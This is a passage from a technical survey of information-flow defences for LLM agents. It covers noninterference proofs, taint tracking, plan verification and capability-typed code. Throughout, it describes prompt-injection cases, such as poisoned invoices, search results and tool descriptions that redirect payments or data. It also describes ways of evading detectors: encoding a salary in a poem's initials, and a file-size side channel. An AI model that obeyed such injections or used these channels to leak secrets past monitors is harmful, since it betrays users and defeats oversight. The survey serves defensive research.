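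Garby and colleagues' main theorem, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, is that for every LLMbda program and every such pair there is a function *ω* with

*μ₀*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *μ₁*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) for every *q*, and Σ *ω*(*q*) ≤ 1.

The two sets of probabilities must be close enough that letting more runs finish could make them identical. If both programs always finish, each set already adds up to 1, so both must equal *ω* and the secret changes nothing visible.

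If a program always returns "standard" for a low salary and "senior" for a high one, *ω* would have to be at least 1 for each word. The total would be at least 2, so the condition fails. If the program always returns "done" for a low salary, but for a high one returns "done" half the time and otherwise gets stuck, setting *ω*("done") to 1 satisfies the condition. The observer can still learn something from the missing results, as with any termination-insensitive property, but the theory gives a limit on how much, which depends on how often runs fail to finish.

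Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition, which compares the probabilities only among runs that finish, and found it incorrect. For example, suppose a program flips a coin and returns the result, but gets stuck if the coin lands heads and the salary is high. Among finished runs, heads comes up half the time when the salary is low and never when it is high, so the simpler definition rejects the program. A termination-insensitive property should accept it, because the salary affects only whether the program finishes.

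The proof constructs *ω* from a second way of running the program, which skips any computation whose label rises above what the observer may see and returns an empty value instead. Skipping can only help a run finish, so each visible result is at least as likely as in the original. Because the second version skips everything that depends on hidden values, it gives the same probabilities from both starting points, and these probabilities are *ω*.

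Garby and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The interpreter that runs LLMbda programs and calls the model is also written in Lean, and a further theorem shows that it follows the definition used in the proof. The proof does not assume that the model is honest or competent, and it covers any code the model writes. It does assume that the program contains all the data sources and tools, so a real mailbox outside the program needs a trustworthy connection that applies the right labels.

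Randori is an agent written in LLMbda as a practical test. Its model writes a plan and tries it out on made-up data, so that it can correct errors without reading anything untrusted. The plan runs on the real accounts only after that. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each, three models and three repetitions, two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. Writing the plan first should be enough to stop 873 of those attacks, so two out of the remaining 423 is the more informative figure. Both successes were on a task in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies. An attacker had changed the file, and the plan had endorsed its contents, deliberately raising their trust label. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because once a program endorses data, the theorem protects secrecy but not trust.

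Without attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5, while CaMeL with policy checks completed 18 with each model. The comparison favours Randori somewhat, since Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Without endorsement, Randori completed 26 runs with MiMo-v2.5 instead of 31.

### What a static checker can reuse

LLMbda applies its rules as the program runs, but the join rule works equally well before it runs. Girrens and Wang use it in SPA's verifier, which goes through a plan in order and gives each step the join of the program-counter label and the labels of all the variables the step uses. A call to a quarantined model follows the same rule as a call to any other tool. `fork` and `clear` would also be easy to check in advance. The checker could treat the conversation as one more variable, save its label at a `fork` and restore it afterwards. It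 wouldn't need to stop programs that send a message inside a secret branch, because it could join the conversation's labels from both branches.

A static checker can't analyze code that the model writes during the run, because that code doesn't exist yet when the checker runs. The checker can assume that any result carries the conversation's label, as LLMbda does, but it can't tell which sinks the code will call, so something has to check the code when it arrives.

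Static checkers also handle the ordinary agent loop poorly. On each pass, the model may call any tool on the list, and the result goes back into the conversation. A checker that gives the conversation one label for all passes must choose a label that covers every source any tool can read. It can then approve the loop only if every sink may receive data from every source. An assistant with both `read_record` and `post` fails the check, whatever the clerk asks it to do. A monitor would let it post the notice before opening Ann's record. Static checking can be useful here only if the program specifies more about which tools it will call and in what order.

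### The argument for tracking meaning

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that classical taint tracking fails on agents and needs a replacement. It gives three reasons. A model can paraphrase what it reads, so that no recognisable piece of the source reaches the sink. A document can influence which tool the model calls without contributing any words to the call. And an agent can save data in one session and use it in another, after the tracker has stopped.

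Their strongest complaint is about false alarms. An agent that reads web pages and writes reports will always have a path from the reading tool to the writing tool. If a tracker flags every such path, its alerts don't show whether a particular report contains anything harmful from a particular page, and reviewers will soon ignore them.

Their alternative, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's log after the run. It first builds a graph of which tool results could have reached each sink, and keeps the graph between sessions. It then looks for evidence that a particular source had an effect:

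1. It checks for a unique marker that it had appended to the source text.
2. It checks for shared strings.
3. It compares meanings, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are.
4. It repeats that comparison for separate chunks of the source, in case the relevant passage is a small part of a long page.
5. If it finds nothing, it applies a counterfactual test, which asks whether the agent would have made the same call without the source.

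The counterfactual test is weaker than it sounds because it relies on a judge model's predictions. In the prompt that Cai and colleagues print, the judge receives the original history and a version with the source replaced by something neutral, and predicts what the agent would have done. The judge also estimates its own confidence.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from the source was meant to reach or influence the sink.

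| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found (of 200) | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms (of 200) | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The baseline label tracker misses 92 of 200 flows, which reflects a weakness in the baseline more than in the join rule. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667, well above the baseline's 0.522. If the sources are labelled correctly and the labels survive in storage, the join rule misses no flow, so it should do at least as well as that detector.

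Cai and colleagues say the baseline relies mainly on source and sink labels and known tool paths. It raised no alerts on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses and suggests that it wasn't properly connected to them. It also missed 23 of the 40 scenarios in which a source influenced a decision. In their main example of this kind, a poisoned search result leads an agent to send its research to an attacker's address. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues define it, would either mark that call as untrusted or hide the search result, including the instruction in it, from the planner model.

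The baseline found only five of 30 flows between sessions or between agents. Cai and colleagues explain that its labels disappear when a session ends. But Costa and colleagues' algorithm labels whatever a tool writes to storage, and a tool that later reads that data passes the label on. The labels survive a restart if the system saves them, as Flowsh does.

The experiment is much better evidence about precision. On the 200 scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and the baseline 106, and the join rule would probably raise more. Having fewer false alarms helps someone investigating an incident. However, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the agent's output was on the same topic as the source but didn't come from it.

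NeuroTaint is unsound. It missed 13 flows, ten of them because the wording had changed too much or the evidence had weakened over several steps. An attacker who knows how it works could ask the agent to encode a salary in the first letters of a poem that shares neither words nor meaning with the record. NeuroTaint also reads the log afterwards, so it finds leaks only once they have happened.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

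Other researchers try to reduce label creep while the program runs by passing on only the labels of inputs that affected the reply. The possible reduction depends on where the effect is measured. Xu and colleagues examined model calls in programs from 2,103 groups of related code repositories and found that 12–14% of the values inserted into prompts had no effect on the reply. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) also follows the data through the code that handles the reply. It tested 353 pairs of a prompt value and a sink, and found a real flow in only 110. A checker that assumed a flow in every pair would be wrong for 69% of them, although ordinary code analysis could remove some of those errors.

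A test that removes one input and checks whether the reply changes fails when another input contains the same information. If Ann's salary is in both her record and an email, removing either leaves the reply unchanged, so the test detects neither source. NeuroTaint's counterfactual test replaces one source at a time, so it has the same weakness.

Another approach measures sensitivity to small changes. *GIF* (2026) nudges the numerical representation of an input and estimates how much information about the nudge an observer could get from the model's output. Suppose a prompt contains a salary of 120,000 and asks whether it exceeds 100,000. The model answers "yes" with near certainty, and would do the same for 121,000. The measured flow is therefore almost zero, even though the salary determined the answer. Xu and colleagues point out that such sensitivity measures contain a factor of 1 − *p*,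 where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word it produced. With Qwen3-8B, *p* exceeded 99% for one in five outputs.

Their own tool, Sightline, uses attention, which gives weights to earlier words as a model produces each new one. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, information can move from one position in the text to another only through attention. Xu and colleagues proved in Lean that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention to that input. If the weights were exactly zero along every route from the input to the output, a checker could safely drop the input's label. In practice the weights are almost never zero, and they also proved that an input can determine the output even when its weights are small. A checker that dropped a label only when the input certainly had no effect would therefore keep nearly every label,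 much as the join rule does.

Sightline instead allows a chosen rate of misses. Xu and colleagues train it on calls where they know which inputs mattered, then use other such calls to set a threshold below which it drops an input. With the threshold set for a 1% miss rate, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows on four models and removed 44–66% of the false ones. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary taint labels, and no attack got past a policy that blocks consequential calls influenced by untrusted data.

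The 1% miss rate is an average over calls that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It doesn't cover an attacker's email, because the attacker can keep rewriting it until the tool drops its label. Even at that rate, a long task with 50 real flows has about a 40% chance of losing at least one label, if the misses are independent. Xu and colleagues also count an input as used only if the reply visibly reflects it, so they may not count a signal hidden in the choice of synonyms as a flow, even though noninterference forbids it.

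FlowSeal, a defence by Shim and colleagues, keeps the join rule, but when the rule would block a message, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and can release it. They prove that no protected information gets out unless this model makes a mistake. In their tests, at most 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, which is a good result, but it only measures how the model performed on the attacks they tried.

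One method keeps more of the original guarantee by changing the reply as well as its label. As Costa and colleagues describe it, Siddiqui and colleagues' *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024) estimates which messages influenced a reply, then has the model write a new reply from those messages alone. A wrong estimate may make the new reply worse, but the reply can't quote a message the model wasn't given when writing it, so the shorter label is correct for explicit secrecy. The method still falls short of noninterference, because the choice of messages depended on all of them, and a reader may be able to infer something from the reply about the ones left out.

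## Can an agent's plan be checked before any tool runs?

A plan gives a static checker much more information than an ordinary agent loop does. If the planner model writes out all its tool calls before the first one runs, the checker can analyse them as a short program that names every source and sink it uses.

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Erik Meijer proposes making this check a standard stage, under the motto "generate, verify, then execute". He compares it to Java's verification of compiled code before running it.

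His example is an assistant that can fetch and send a user's mail. The user asks for a summary of her inbox, and one of the emails tells the assistant to send a summary to an outside address. If the assistant has to write the whole plan before reading any mail, as in CaMeL, the email can't add that step.

A bad step can still get into the plan by other routes. The planner model reads the descriptions of its tools, and whoever wrote the mail tool's description may have put the same instruction there. The user may also be the one trying to get the data out. In simplified form, the plan would then be:

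```
emails  = fetch_mail()
summary = summarize(emails)
send_email(outside_address, summary)
return summary
```

In Meijer's rule, the source is the mailbox tool's result and the sink is the body of an outgoing email. The rule applies only if the recipient is outside the company. An ordinary taint query, in a tool such as CodeQL or Semgrep, can search the plan for a path from source to sink. In this plan, the path runs from `emails` through `summary` to the message body, so the system rejects the plan before fetching any mail.

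The query finds this path only if it applies the join rule to `summarize`, which is a model call. It would also miss an implicit flow, such as a plan that sends the word "hello" to an outsider only if the inbox contains a certain message. If the plan looks up the recipient's address during the run, the checker can't determine beforehand whether the address is outside the company, so it has to treat it as outside.

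Meijer expects that planning ahead will help models reason, but says that nobody has formally measured the effect.

### Six kinds of step

SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. After a single planning call, one program checks the plan's form and another checks its flows. If the plan passes, an interpreter runs it exactly as written and can't add, drop or reorder steps.

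The plan can contain six kinds of step:

| Step | What it does | What the flow checker does |
|---|---|---|
| `retrieve` | Loads a result saved from an earlier request | Restores the saved label and joins it with the program-counter label |
| `tool` | Calls one named tool | Checks the inputs against the tool's limits, then labels the result |
| `q-llm` | Has a quarantined model read data and fill in a fixed format | Gives the result the joined label of the inputs and the program counter |
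| `display` | Shows something to the user | Replaces any item that breaks the display's limits with a marker |
| `condition` | Runs one of two branches | Checks both branches under a program-counter label that includes the test's label |
| `loop` | Runs some steps once for each item in a collection | Checks those steps under a program-counter label that includes the collection's label |

Steps can't compute anything in their arguments. An argument is a constant, a variable, a field of a variable, or a list or record made of these. The language has no arithmetic, no text templates and no way to define a function, so a plan that needs the sum of two prices has to get it from a tool or a quarantined model. A condition makes a single comparison or checks that a value exists. It can't contain "and" or "or", but a plan can nest conditions to get the same effect.

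Each value has separate labels for secrecy and trust. When a step combines values, the result is as secret as all of them together and no more trusted than the least trusted one. Each tool has a ceiling on how secret its input may be and a floor on how trusted that input must be. Each tool also has a baseline label for what it returns, because a tool that reads a mailbox returns private, untrusted text even if its arguments are public and trusted.

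For each step, the checker applies the join rule to the program-counter label and the labels of the variables the step uses. A tool call passes if the combined label's secrecy part is within the tool's ceiling and its trust part is at or above the tool's floor. The tool's result gets the join of the combined label and the tool's baseline.

### A plan worked by hand

Suppose a payroll clerk asks an assistant to mark Ann as senior in a confidential staff report if her record puts her in that pay band, and to tell the benefits firm that the office is closed on Friday. In simplified notation, the plan is:

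```
1  record = tool read_record("Ann")
2  answer = q-llm("Which pay band is this?", record)
3  condition answer.band equals "senior":
4      tool add_to_report("Ann is senior")
5  tool post("We're closed on Friday")
```

The request is public and trusted, so the plan's constants and the starting program counter have the label {} and are trusted. `read_record` accepts the request's label, and its baseline is {name, salary} and trusted. The report's ceiling is {name, salary}, `post`'s is {}, and both tools require trusted inputs. The table shows the label at each step of this plan and of two slightly changed versions.

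| Step | Plan as written | Step 5 moved inside the branch | Step 1 reads an email from Ann instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `record`: {name, salary}, trusted | `record`: {name, salary}, trusted | `record`: {name, salary}, untrusted |
| 2 | `answer`: {name, salary}, trusted | `answer`: {name, salary}, trusted | `answer`: {name, salary}, untrusted |
| 3 | Branch: {name, salary}, trusted | Branch: {name, salary}, trusted | Branch: {name, salary}, untrusted |
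| 4 | Call: {name, salary}, trusted. Passes | Call: {name, salary}, trusted. Passes | Call: {name, salary}, untrusted. **Rejected** |
| 5 | Call: {}, trusted. Passes | Call: {name, salary}, trusted. **Rejected** | Not reached |

In the plan as written, the text in step 4 is a constant, but the call still carries the label of the test that decides whether it runs. After the branch, the program-counter label returns to {}, so the notice to the benefits firm passes. The model wrote that notice before anything had opened Ann's record. In an agent loop, the model would have read the record first, so the join rule would have blocked the same notice.

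If step 5 were inside the branch, the firm would hear about Friday only if Ann were senior. The checker rejects that plan before any tool runs, regardless of what Ann earns. The version that reads an email has no secrecy problem at step 4, but the report accepts only trusted inputs, and the email is untrusted because Ann could have written anything in it.

### Why this check can be sound

Every step of a plan in SPA's language names its tool and the values it uses. The plan can't run a string as code, look up a tool by a computed name, or change an object through a second variable, all of which a plan in Python could do. The checker therefore doesn't have to estimate a call graph or work out which variables share an object.

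The language also rules out Fenton's leak, which CaMeL's interpreter misses. That leak needs a variable that is set before a branch and may be reassigned inside it. In SPA, a plan can't reassign a variable, and a variable created inside a branch disappears when the branch ends. A branch can therefore affect later steps only by calling a tool, and the checker tests each tool call under the program-counter label.

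The check still over-approximates, so it can reject a plan that leaks nothing. For example, if a plan branches on Ann's pay but sends the benefits firm the same notice either way, the checker rejects it, even though the firm learns nothing about her pay from the notice.

Girrens and Wang argue that their language makes the flows easy to check, but they don't prove that the checker is sound. They call a plan safe if every step obeys the label rules, and they have no theorem connecting this to what an observer could learn from a run. Denning and Denning's proof for their compiler had the same gap.

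A proof for such a small language looks feasible, but it would have to account for failures. The interpreter ends the request if a step reads a field that doesn't exist. Suppose only senior staff have a `bonus` field, and a plan passes `record.bonus` to a quarantined model just before posting the Friday notice. The notice carries the label {}, so the checker allows it, but the firm receives it only if Ann is senior. So the checker can guarantee at most termination-insensitive noninterference.

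It would also need an assumption about storage outside the plan. The checker labels a tool's result using the call's inputs and the tool's baseline, and doesn't track what other tools have written. If one tool saves a salary to a file and another reads the file back with a public baseline, the salary loses its label. Whoever sets the baselines must ensure that each reading tool's baseline covers everything any tool may write to the same place.

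The `display` step seems to have a flaw. When a display inside a branch breaks the secrecy limit, the checker replaces the hidden item with a marker, but the interpreter shows the marker only if that branch runs. If the branch depends on a test of Ann's pay, a reader who isn't allowed to see her pay could learn the test's result from whether the marker appears. Removing such displays altogether, including the marker, would fix this.

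### What the check costs

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on a version that splits each task into two to five successive requests, so that later requests depend on earlier results. They used GPT-5.4-nano, and each setting had 949 runs with an attack.

| | Tasks completed, no flow checks | Tasks completed, flow checks | Attacks succeeded, no flow checks | Attacks succeeded, flow checks |
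|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Multi-query version | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The 0.4% is four runs, all on one banking task. In three, the agent made an unauthorised transfer, and in the other it changed the user's password. Text that a quarantined model had read became an argument to the transfer or password tool, and the flow checks blocked all four. The 0.2% is two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though the checker had rejected the plan.

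As with CaMeL, making the plan first stopped nearly all the attacks. The flow checks stopped the remaining few but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. They matter more against an attacker who supplies a false account number without changing the plan.

Tasks also fail for reasons other than flow checks. With the checks off, about 81% of runs reached the execution stage but only 53% of tasks succeeded, partly because the planner model wrote incomplete or incorrect plans. A stronger model would probably write better ones. SPA also has a mode that hides the installed tools' descriptions from the planner model, which would keep out the hostile descriptions that Meijer warns about. In this mode, a model invents the tools that the request seems to need, and a later stage matches them to real ones. The matching failed in about three-quarters of runs, and the agent completed only 14.1%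 of tasks even without flow checks.

### Which tasks are lost

A distinction from Costa and colleagues helps explain which tasks a checked plan can do. For a task *t*, let *D* be the set of states that the agent's data could be in, and let *S*(*t*, *d*) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is in state *d*. A sequence consists of tool calls and a final answer. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence solves it in every state:

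⋂ *S*(*t*, *d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*.

A task is data-dependent if the content of the data determines which tool calls the agent makes, and data-independent otherwise. In the paper's examples, a call that passes on a variable counts as the same call whatever the variable contains. Sending someone the top three emails is therefore data-independent, and so is sending a summary of them, even though a quarantined model has to write the summary. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is data-dependent.

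By definition, a planner can write the calls for a data-independent task before it sees any data. Some data-dependent tasks also fit into a plan. SPA can express the calendar task by having a quarantined model check the emails for a meeting request, then branching on the result. But the emails are untrusted, so everything inside the branch is untrusted too, and the checker rejects the plan if the calendar tool requires trusted inputs. A task such as "do what this file says" is harder still, because the planner doesn't know which tools the file's instructions will require.

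If these were the only losses, the drop in completed tasks with SPA's flow checks on would be largest where data-dependent tasks are most common. The table compares that drop with Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no quarantined model needed | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, quarantined model needed | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
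| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Drop in SPA's completion rate (percentage points) | 25.0 | 35.0 | 6.25 | 28.6 |

The size of the drop doesn't match the number of data-dependent tasks. Travel has the largest drop but few data-dependent tasks, while Banking has the smallest drop and the most data-dependent tasks. Banking has only 16 tasks, though, so a single task accounts for 6.25 points. In the multi-query version, every set of tasks lost about 19 points or more.

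SPA also can't complete some data-independent tasks because its trust rule covers every argument of a call. Suppose a plan summarises some emails and sends the summary to a manager. The user chose the action and the recipient, but the summary is untrusted. SPA combines the labels of all the arguments before comparing them with the tool's floor, so a mail tool that requires a trusted recipient must also reject an untrusted message. The trust rule that FIDES applies on AgentDojo depends only on whether untrusted data influenced the decision to make the call. Costa and colleagues say that, with an ideal model, FIDES should therefore complete every data-independent task.

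Much of SPA's loss therefore comes from its coarse rules rather than from checking plans before they run. Girrens and Wang suggest giving each argument its own trust requirement and labelling the fields of a record separately. A static checker could handle both. They also suggest adding endorsement, so that a plan could raise a value's trust label after an explicit check.

### Results saved for later requests

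Emails that the agent hasn't read yet can't affect a plan written in advance, but something it read earlier and saved to memory may. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. An attacker has put their own account number and a hidden instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the planner model reads the saved invoice, the hidden instruction may change the plan. If it doesn't, the plan may be what the user wanted and still send the money to the attacker's account.

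SPA shows the planner model only a description of the invoice, so the hidden instruction can't reach the planner. The account number keeps its untrusted label from Monday, and the checker rejects the payment if the payment tool requires trusted inputs. It would also reject payment of a genuine invoice from the same source.

The planner model could usually find saved values even when they were hidden from it. When a result it needed had been saved, it retrieved that result 95.4% of the time without flow checks and 89.9% with them. The rates were 80.1% and 73.4% when including cases where an earlier request had failed to save anything.

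The tests provide much less evidence about security between requests because, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, AgentDojo's attacks weren't designed to wait in an agent's memory. Even when they turned off the flow checks and showed the planner model the saved values, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded.

### Letting the model repair its plan

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) translates each plan into Dafny, a language with an automatic program verifier. The verifier tries to prove that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the organisation's policies. The planner model can revise a rejected plan up to eight times, using Soteria's explanations of what went wrong.

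Such a verifier can also catch mistakes that aren't leaks. In an example from Meijer, who also suggested Dafny, a user asks an agent to delete two text files, and the model plans to delete every text file. This plan meets the stated goal of removing the two files, so the verifier will reject it only if the specification also requires every other file to remain.

Some of Soteria's policies concern data flow. One airline policy requires the refund amount to come from a reservation lookup. The verifier records which tool results contributed to each value and checks that the lookup contributed to the refund amount. The check passes even if a stranger's email also contributed, which a taint rule would forbid.

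On 50 airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% without breaking a policy, compared with 56% for the best of four alternatives. It broke no policies on any of 207 tasks across three benchmarks. This is expected, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that Soteria's monitor enforces by blocking calls. The gain in completed tasks is more informative, but it didn't appear everywhere. On 43 long tasks involving files and documents, Soteria completed 18.6% with the same model. An agent without safeguards completed 30.2%, though it broke a policy in more than half of those.

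The check before the run prevented few violations by itself. On the airline tasks, adding it to an agent that already wrote plans reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. In Soteria, a model carries out the plan and may depart from it, so a proof about the plan doesn't guarantee anything about the run. The agent also goes ahead with a partly verified plan if it runs out of retries. The monitor covers both cases. SPA has neither problem because its interpreter runs only what the checker approved.

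The advance check is more useful for steps that have to happen later. For example, one policy requires the agent to read a file back after writing to it. A monitor can block a write but can't make the agent read the file afterwards. The verifier can require every successful path through the plan to include that read.

Soteria's planner model can also build plans from smaller ones that have already passed the verifier, such as a standard procedure for cancelling a booking. With these smaller plans, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed retries, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which developers verify plan templates in advance and the system checks that each new plan fits its template. The survey found no study that gives a soundness guarantee before the run for agents that choose each step after seeing the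 result of the previous one.

### Checking a fixed workflow

Many developers set the order of an agent's steps themselves. Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI let them describe an agent as a graph, in which each node is a model call, a tool call or a person's approval, and the arrows show which steps may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts this graph from agents built in any of four frameworks and checks it before the agent is deployed.

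Some of its checks look for design mistakes, such as a step that drafts an email but leads to no further step. Another tests whether a sensitive action always requires a person's approval. The tool removes every approval node from the graph, then tests whether the agent can still reach the action. If it can't, every path to the action goes through an approval.

Developers can also write rules about the order of events. The tool turns each rule into a small state machine and checks it along every path in the graph. Xavier and colleagues prove that if this search finds no violation, no run that follows the graph can break the rule. The search includes paths that the agent would never take, so it can raise false alarms.

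The proof depends on extracting the right graph. For LangGraph, the tool identifies an approval node by the word "human" in its name, so it would presumably accept a node called `human_resources_lookup` as a person's approval. The rules can also check less than they appear to. One example rule requires a human review after the agent drafts an email, but the state machine Xavier and colleagues define for it reports a violation only if the agent drafts a second email before the review. A workflow that drafts one email, sends it without review and stops would pass.

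They tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written, some with deliberate defects. It found structural defects in five and found that ten had no human approval step. In one workflow, it also found a missing review that ten random simulated runs had not revealed. These results show that the tool works on known kinds of mistake, but not how common those mistakes are in real agents.

Agentproof checks the order of steps but doesn't track data. A company could use it to forbid any run that both opens a salary record and posts to the benefits firm. That rule would block a leak of Ann's salary, but it would also block the notice about Friday, because its graph doesn't record what data each call carries.

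## Can a type system keep secrets in when an agent writes general-purpose code?

SPA's plan language is easy to check because it can do little. An agent that writes in an ordinary programming language can sort, filter and calculate without a separate tool for each operation, but its code can also use most of the features that defeat taint checkers for Java and Python.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check agent-written code without tracing where each secret goes. In its system, TACIT, agents write Scala, a general-purpose language. The compiler lets code compute on a secret only if that code has no way to send anything anywhere.

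### Rights listed in a function's type

A capability is a value that lets the code holding it do something specific, such as write to a particular file or contact a particular website. In most languages, any code can open a file or a network connection, but in a capability-safe language, code needs a capability to do so and can't forge one.

Dennis and Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966, and older capability languages enforce them only while a program runs. Capture checking, an experimental extension of Scala 3, also records them in types. A function of type `Int -> String` takes a whole number, returns text and holds no capabilities, so it is called pure. A function of type `Int ->{net} String` may use the capability `net`, and one of type `Int => String` may use any capability. The compiler works out the set in braces from the function's body. The set includes `net` if the body uses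 `net` or calls another function that holds it. The set is an over-approximation, since a function may hold a capability and never use it.

A function's type therefore works much like a flow summary. The compiler checks the function against its type once, then uses the type wherever the program calls the function or passes it on, so it doesn't need a call graph of the whole program. This helps a lot in general-purpose code, where programs store functions in variables and pass them to other functions. Odersky and colleagues point out that tracing such functions precisely can take exponential time. CaMeL avoids the problem by not letting agents define functions.

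Types can also limit how long an agent's access lasts. When an agent requests access to a folder, TACIT creates a capability, runs a block of the agent's code with it, and cancels it when the block ends. If the block tries to return a function that reads a file later, the compiler rejects the code, because the function's type would have to list the folder capability, which has no meaning outside the block.

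### Computing on a secret without sending it

TACIT puts each secret in a container called `Classified`. In simplified form, its definition is:

```
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

Here `T` is the type of the secret. The `map` method applies a function `f` to the secret and puts the result in a new container. The thin arrow means `f` must be pure. The agent's code has no method for taking the secret out of the container.

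Suppose a payroll agent reads Ann's salary as a `Classified[Int]`, and `post` requires the capability `net`:

```
val salary = read_salary("Ann")

// accepted
val band = salary.map(s => if s > 100000 then "senior" else "standard")

// rejected
salary.map(s => post(benefits_site, s.toString))
```

The function in the accepted call compares two numbers and picks a word. It holds no capabilities, so its type is `Int -> String`, and `band` becomes a `Classified[String]`. The agent can process `band` further or save it to a classified file, but can't post it, because `post` accepts only plain text.

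In the rejected call, the function uses `post`, so its type lists `net`. `map` requires a function whose type lists no capabilities, so the compiler reports a type error before any of the code runs. In one of TACIT's experiments, an agent tried to print an access key from inside `map`. The compiler rejected that code too, because printing also requires a capability.

The accepted call contains an implicit flow, but here the container does the work of a program-counter label. Code outside `map` can't test a classified value, so every branch on the salary is inside a pure function, and the branch can affect only a result that stays classified. An agent might try to get around this with an outside variable, as in Fenton's example:

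```
var senior = false
salary.map(s => if s > 100000 then senior = true)
post(benefits_site, senior.toString)
```

The compiler rejects the second line. As Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* explains, a mutable variable counts as a capability, so the type of the function passed to `map` lists `senior`.

`Classified` is cruder than the labels in the payroll script. It separates secret data from everything else but has no categories that would let the staff log receive names but not salaries. It also over-approximates, so `map` would reject a function that tells the benefits firm about the Friday closure, even if the function ignored the salary.

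### How TACIT works

TACIT treats the planner model as a possible attacker. The model sends Scala code, which TACIT runs only if it compiles. If it doesn't, the model gets the compiler's error messages and can try again. Files in folders marked as secret arrive as `Classified` values.

When the agent's code prints something, TACIT sends the text through two channels, one to the planner model and one only to the user's terminal. Both carry the same text unless the value is classified, in which case the planner model receives `Classified(****)` and the user sees the content. A user can therefore ask for a summary of a secret contract and read the summary without the planner model receiving any of the contract's text.

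A second model, which the user trusts and can run locally, writes the summary. The agent calls it through the `chat` function, which takes and returns classified text. This is the Dual LLM pattern with the compiler enforcing the separation. Classified values stay wrapped in later requests, which prevents label creep in the conversation. The protection ends if the user copies text from the terminal into the next request.

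Full Scala would let an agent escape these rules. For instance, a type cast tells the compiler to treat a value as a different type, so it could pass off a function that uses the network as a pure one. TACIT therefore compiles agents' code in safe mode, a restricted version of Scala that bans unchecked casts, reflection and the annotations that turn off checks. Safe mode also tracks every change to mutable data and limits which library code an agent can call. Programmers can compile a library in safe mode or mark it with `@assumeSafe`. According to Scala's *Safe Mode* documentation, they are responsible for verifying anything they mark.

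TACIT's trusted base consists of:

- the Scala compiler, including capture checking, safe mode and a built-in list of standard library components that count as safe
- TACIT's own library, about 1,000 lines that agents can share, and the tools that developers add for each task
- the runtime that executes the code and separates the two output channels
- the trusted model and the service that runs it, which must not carry text over from one query to the next

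The library is the easiest of these to get wrong, because its methods can reveal secrets in ways that the types don't show. TACIT's published interface includes a method for writing classified text to a file and one that returns a file's size as a plain number. An agent could combine them:

```
writeClassified(file, salary.map(s => "x" * s))
access(file).size
```

If Ann earns 120,000, the first line writes 120,000 letters and the second returns 120000. The function passed to `map` is pure and both lines have the right types. The planner model would learn the salary unless `size` refuses to work on classified files, and the interface's description mentions no such refusal. Adding that refusal is simple, but someone has to look for every such combination. SPA has a similar problem when one tool writes to a file and another reads it.

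Exceptions need a safeguard at run time. A function inside `map` could fail only when the salary exceeds 100,000, so a visible failure would reveal that it does. Safe mode allows exceptions because almost any operation can cause one, from dividing by zero to running out of memory. TACIT catches the exception and turns it into a value that can stay classified. Its guarantee doesn't cover leaks through timing or termination.

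### What the experiments measured

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a folder of access keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with ten prompt injections. In another 11 tasks, a user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them, such as a system administrator. They ran each model through all 131 trials twice, once with `Classified` and once with the secrets as plain text. A trial counted as a leak if secret content appeared in the agent's output.

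| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a leak, classified | 131 of 131 | 131 of 131 |
| Trials without a leak, plain text | 129 of 131 (98.5%) | 120 of 131 (91.6%) |
| Malicious requests without a leak, plain text | 9 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, classified | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, plain text | 83.3% | 88.3% |

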